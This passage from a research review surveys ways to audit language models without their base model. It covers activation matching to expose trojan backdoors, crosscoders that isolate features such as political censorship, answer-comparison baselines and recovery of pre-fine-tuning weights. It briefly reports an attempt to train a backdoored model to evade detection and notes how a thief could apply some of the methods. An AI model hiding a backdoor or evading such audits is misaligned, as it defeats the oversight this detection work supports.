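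The trojans' high scores are hard to interpret, however. The method could not identify their triggers because these are arbitrary strings that resemble no ordinary prompt. The prompts it ranked highest were instead requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. Any two chat models with separate safety training refuse somewhat different requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to tell tampering from these ordinary differences. They argue that the mismatch is too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary. An untampered third chat model built on the same base would have been a useful control.

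The paper describes the censorship tests inconsistently. One passage describes the anchors as only sharing a family with the suspects, while another describes training Qwen2.5's base model to match its chat version, which would make the anchor a direct ancestor. The signal was weak either way. Qwen2.5 reached 0.54 when the mismatch was measured by plain distance instead of cosine, but none of the top ten groups for DeepSeek were relevant.

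The appendix has the clearest test of a missing baseline. The researchers repeated two of the Qwen experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, an unrelated model, as the anchor. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries and Qwen's have 3,584, so the researchers trained an extra layer to convert one into the other.

| Backdoor | Anchor | nDCG, whole ranking | nDCG, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist replies | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the ancestor | 0.73 | 0.54 |
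| Sexist replies | Llama 3.1 8B, unrelated | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Romantic advances | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the ancestor | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Romantic advances | Llama 3.1 8B, unrelated | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Either | Random order | 0.28 | 0.02 |

With the unrelated anchor, the cosine ranking kept about a quarter of its advantage over a random order, and plain distance kept between 33% and 40%. The fall in the top ten matters more in practice, since an investigator would read those prompts first. Part of the loss may come from the layer matching, because the researchers matched only one layer with the Llama anchor and many with the Qwen one. Even so, this directly measures the effect of replacing an ancestor with an unrelated model, and the loss is large.

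The method also can't detect a behaviour that has no narrow trigger. A model that flatters everyone would do so on the 10,000 training prompts, so the anchor would learn to match it and the mismatch would disappear. The method would therefore miss many habits that ordinary post-training might produce. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, most results come from a single run, and one language model supplied both the prompts and the relevance ratings.

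Trying to evade the method weakened the backdoor, at least in the Harry Potter case. When the researchers trained the suspect model to keep its activations close to the original model's, the relevant group fell from 1st to 86th at the strongest setting, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it.

Activation matching might also help pick out backdoor-related text from what a suspect model produces without a prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text ranked second when they scored the samples by plain distance. Such a ranking could make sampling from a single snapshot more useful, because reading every sample is slow. The researchers have not tested sampling with activation matching on other models.

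### Reserving features for one model

An investigator can also leave both models unchanged and learn one dictionary for both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), the fellowship project that found the copyright feature in gpt-oss-20b, did this with models from different developers.

An ordinary crosscoder favours features that both models can use. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three sections before training starts. For models A and B,

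x̂(A) = sum over the A-only and shared features

x̂(B) = sum over the B-only and shared features

An A-only feature has no decoder vector for B, so it cannot become a shared feature. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that exist in only one language.

The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The two models in each comparison split text into different tokens, so the researchers first aligned the tokens to make each pair of activations cover the same text. They trained on 100 million of these pairs from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats.

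Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Suppressing the feature made its answers more truthful, and amplifying the feature made it produce propaganda. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made Llama assert the superiority of the United States, but suppressing it had no clear effect. The DeepSeek model had a party-alignment feature like Qwen's, but DeepSeek built this model on Qwen3 8B, so the similarity is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

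The reserved sections can cause false alarms, because every feature in the A-only section counts as exclusive to A by design, even if B has the same concept. On artificial data where the exclusive concepts were known, the new crosscoder found more of them than an ordinary one did, but it generally also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this tradeoff is worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily.

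They therefore checked exclusivity without using the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to carry a feature across. They then steered each model with its own version of the feature and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is

6 − similarity

so a feature whose effect doesn't carry over at all scores 5. All the main features scored 5. In a further test on 30 prompts, the party-alignment and American exceptionalism features strongly affected their own model and barely affected the other one.

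The researchers trained five crosscoders for the first pair, with different random starts and section sizes. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese features in only two or three. An auditor who trained only one crosscoder could easily miss a feature.

An auditor would also face many false leads. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most features in the exclusive sections do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They picked out potentially concerning features by their automatic descriptions and then tested them by steering. They found the political features partly because earlier research on censorship had led them to look for such features.

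The copyright feature, which surprised the researchers, is the best evidence that another model can stand in for a missing baseline. OpenAI has not released a base model for gpt-oss-20b, so no outsider could have found the feature by comparing the model with its own base. Comparing it with an unrelated model was enough to locate a mechanism that controls its refusals.

### What an unrelated model adds to the difference

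Comparing a suspect with an unrelated model gives the sum of two differences:

suspect − unrelated = (suspect − base) + (base − unrelated)

The first bracket is the change post-training made to the suspect model. The second contains every difference between the suspect's base model and the other model, including differences in pretraining data and design, and the effects of the other model's post-training.

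Suppose 12% of a suspect's answers contain a claim to have feelings, compared with 10% for its missing base and 1% for an unrelated model. The investigator sees a gap of 11 percentage points, but post-training caused only 2 of them. Comparison with a different unrelated model whose rate is 14% would wrongly suggest that post-training lowered the rate. These figures are invented, but the Qwen result is ambiguous in the same way. The party-alignment feature could have come from Chinese text in the pretraining data or from deliberate training afterwards, and the comparison with Llama can't show which.

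Comparing the suspect model with several unrelated models would help show whether a behaviour is unusual. If none of ten models from different developers has it, the investigator has a good reason to look further. The comparison wouldn't show when in training the behaviour arose, though, because an unusual pretraining dataset could also have produced it.

"Exclusive" also has a limited meaning in these comparisons. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but they point out that Llama may well have the concept too.

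In preliminary experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, a crosscoder with reserved sections handled mirrored features poorly, much as earlier crosscoders had. An investigator who does have the base model may therefore be better off with another method.

### Comparing written answers

The easiest comparison with an unrelated model uses only its answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, neither of which requires weights.

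In the simpler method, both models answer the same 1,000 user prompts. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives riskier advice". The other method passes all the answers through a third model equipped with an SAE and looks for features that activate more often on one model's answers. This method uses only the text of the answers, not the activations of the models that wrote them, so the study doesn't compare language-model judges with crosscoders.

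Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. They used two measures:

frequency = share of prompts on which the behaviour appears

accuracy = share of those prompts on which the hypothesis names the right model

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three comparisons, and language-model raters scored their hypotheses as about equally interesting. They differed mainly in the level of description. When a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite started using more tables, the simpler method reported that the model used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that table use rose from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers.

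Both methods also worked on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The simpler method described the advice as unethical, dangerous or harmful. That hypothesis identified the right model every time, but the behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of prompts. Only the simpler method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

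Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They detected shorter answers and other side effects of the training instead. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to their prompts, so comparing those answers could not reveal it.

All three comparisons were between versions of the same model, so these results don't show how well the approach works when there is no related model to compare against. An investigator could also use it on two unrelated models, and a thief could run it with any public chatbot. But responses from unrelated chatbots probably differ in length, tone and layout on almost every prompt, so a behaviour that appears on 3.4% of prompts would be a small group of differences among many large ones.

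An investigator could reduce this problem by choosing prompts on a suspected subject, or by using several reference models and keeping only the ways the suspect differs from all of them. Neither idea has a published test in this setting. The approach is still a sensible first step because it needs few resources and produces descriptions people can check directly.

### Recovering the original weights

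An investigator might try to recover the missing base model instead of finding a substitute. One final snapshot isn't enough to do this, but several models fine-tuned from the same base can be enough if the change fine-tuning made to each one is simple.

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed this for models fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, so the change has a low rank, r. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an unrestricted change involves almost 17 million numbers, while a LoRA change of rank 16 involves about 131,000. The fine-tuned matrices are therefore

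Wᵢ = W(base) + Mᵢ, where the rank of Mᵢ is at most r

The investigator has the Wᵢ but neither W(base) nor any Mᵢ. The method, Spectral DeTuning, looks for one shared matrix that leaves only a low-rank remainder in every model:

1. Take the average of the fine-tuned matrices as a first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each fine-tuned matrix, and use singular value decomposition to keep the r largest parts of the result. This is the estimate of that model's change.
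3. Subtract each estimated change from its own model, and average what remains to get a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops improving.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the recovery method on Mistral 7B, once with 12 versions fine-tuned with SFT and once with 8 versions fine-tuned with DPO. They averaged the logarithm of the squared error over the layers. The typical squared error fell from about 10^−8.7 in a single fine-tuned model to 10^−16.5 in the recovered one for SFT, and from 10^−9.9 to 10^−22.1 for DPO. The recovered models also wrote answers very similar to the originals'. The calculation uses no training data, doesn't run the model, and can take less than five minutes on a group of desktop graphics cards.

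For models that meet its conditions, this method almost completely solves the problem of a missing baseline, since an investigator could use the recovered weights with any of the diffing methods. But it needs several relatives, and Horwitz and colleagues leave models with fully retrained weights to future work, calling them probably the hardest case. They also knew of no major model family that a developer had released in several versions aligned with LoRA.

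A thief could not use the method with only one snapshot, but might be able to with several customised versions of a commercial model if the company had made each one with LoRA. The calculation would then recover the versions' last common ancestor, probably the company's finished assistant rather than its base model. That would help the thief explain the customisation but not the company's own post-training.

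The same mathematics can test whether two models are related. The difference between the weights of two models fine-tuned with LoRA has low rank only if both started from the same weights. Horwitz and colleagues used this to spot a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 among versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. An investigator with a set of possible relatives could use this test to discard the wrong ones.

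### Restoring base-like behaviour

Making a model behave like a base model is easier than recovering the base model's weights. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) describes how Jack Morris made gpt-oss-20b behave like one by training a rank-16 LoRA update on three of its layers, about 0.3% of its parameters. He used some 20,000 web documents, and the training took four days on eight GPUs.

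The resulting model continues ordinary text without reasoning first, and it reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. It still sometimes acts like a polite chatbot when the text is laid out as a conversation, and it can reason when given OpenAI's original chat format. Outsiders don't have the real base model, so they can't measure how closely the two models' predictions match.

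The rebuilt model would be useless as a baseline for weights. Call Morris's update U. Then

W(rebuilt) = W(final) + U

W(final) − W(rebuilt) = −U

Subtracting the rebuilt model from gpt-oss-20b gives only the update Morris made to the three layers he trained. It gives no direct information about what OpenAI changed in the other layers.

Retraining can move the weights further from the original while improving behaviour. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026), researchers damaged five small language models and compared ways of repairing them. They measured the distance to the original weights on a scale where 0 is the original model and 1 is the damaged one. After repair with LoRA, the five models scored between 1.01 and 1.40, so all had moved further from the original. Methods that directly corrected the damaged weights scored between 0.06 and 0.49. LoRA adds a change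 that compensates for the damage without necessarily reversing it.

*HyperRepair* (2026) also restores abilities without restoring weights, by attaching a small side network to a fine-tuned model to bring back general skills that the fine-tuning had weakened. The repaired models reached 93.4% of their base models' average score on general tests and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on the specialised subject. Keeping the specialised skill is useful for someone who wants a capable model, but a baseline should lack whatever the fine-tuning added.

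Simple adjustments to the outputs restore much less. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) studied 14 pairs of base and derived models in which the derived model had become worse at predicting web text. Adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score recovered less than 10% of the loss. Also adjusting the temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less evenly spread, raised this to at most 36%. The same two adjustments together recovered 29% of the loss in a simulation with random damage, so partial recovery doesn't show that they have reversed what training did.

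Some diagnoses depend on the base model's actual weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method for estimating which texts were used in fine-tuning. The method uses labels produced by the final model to calculate how candidate texts would change the base model's weights. A rebuilt base model with different weights could give different answers, and nobody has shown that it would be close enough.

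Methods that compare only outputs, such as Diff Mining, could in principle use a base rebuilt by retraining the model on ordinary web documents. The difference in logits between the two models might reveal assistant habits that the retraining removed. It probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor or an implanted false fact, because the retraining is unlikely to remove either. Both models would then have the hidden behaviour, and subtracting their logits would cancel it.

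For the same reason, a rebuilt base would be an unreliable guide to whether a behaviour began in pretraining or post-training. A bias in the rebuilt model might have come from pretraining, or it might have come from post-training and survived the retraining. If the bias was absent, the real base might still have had it, and retraining on web documents might have removed it.
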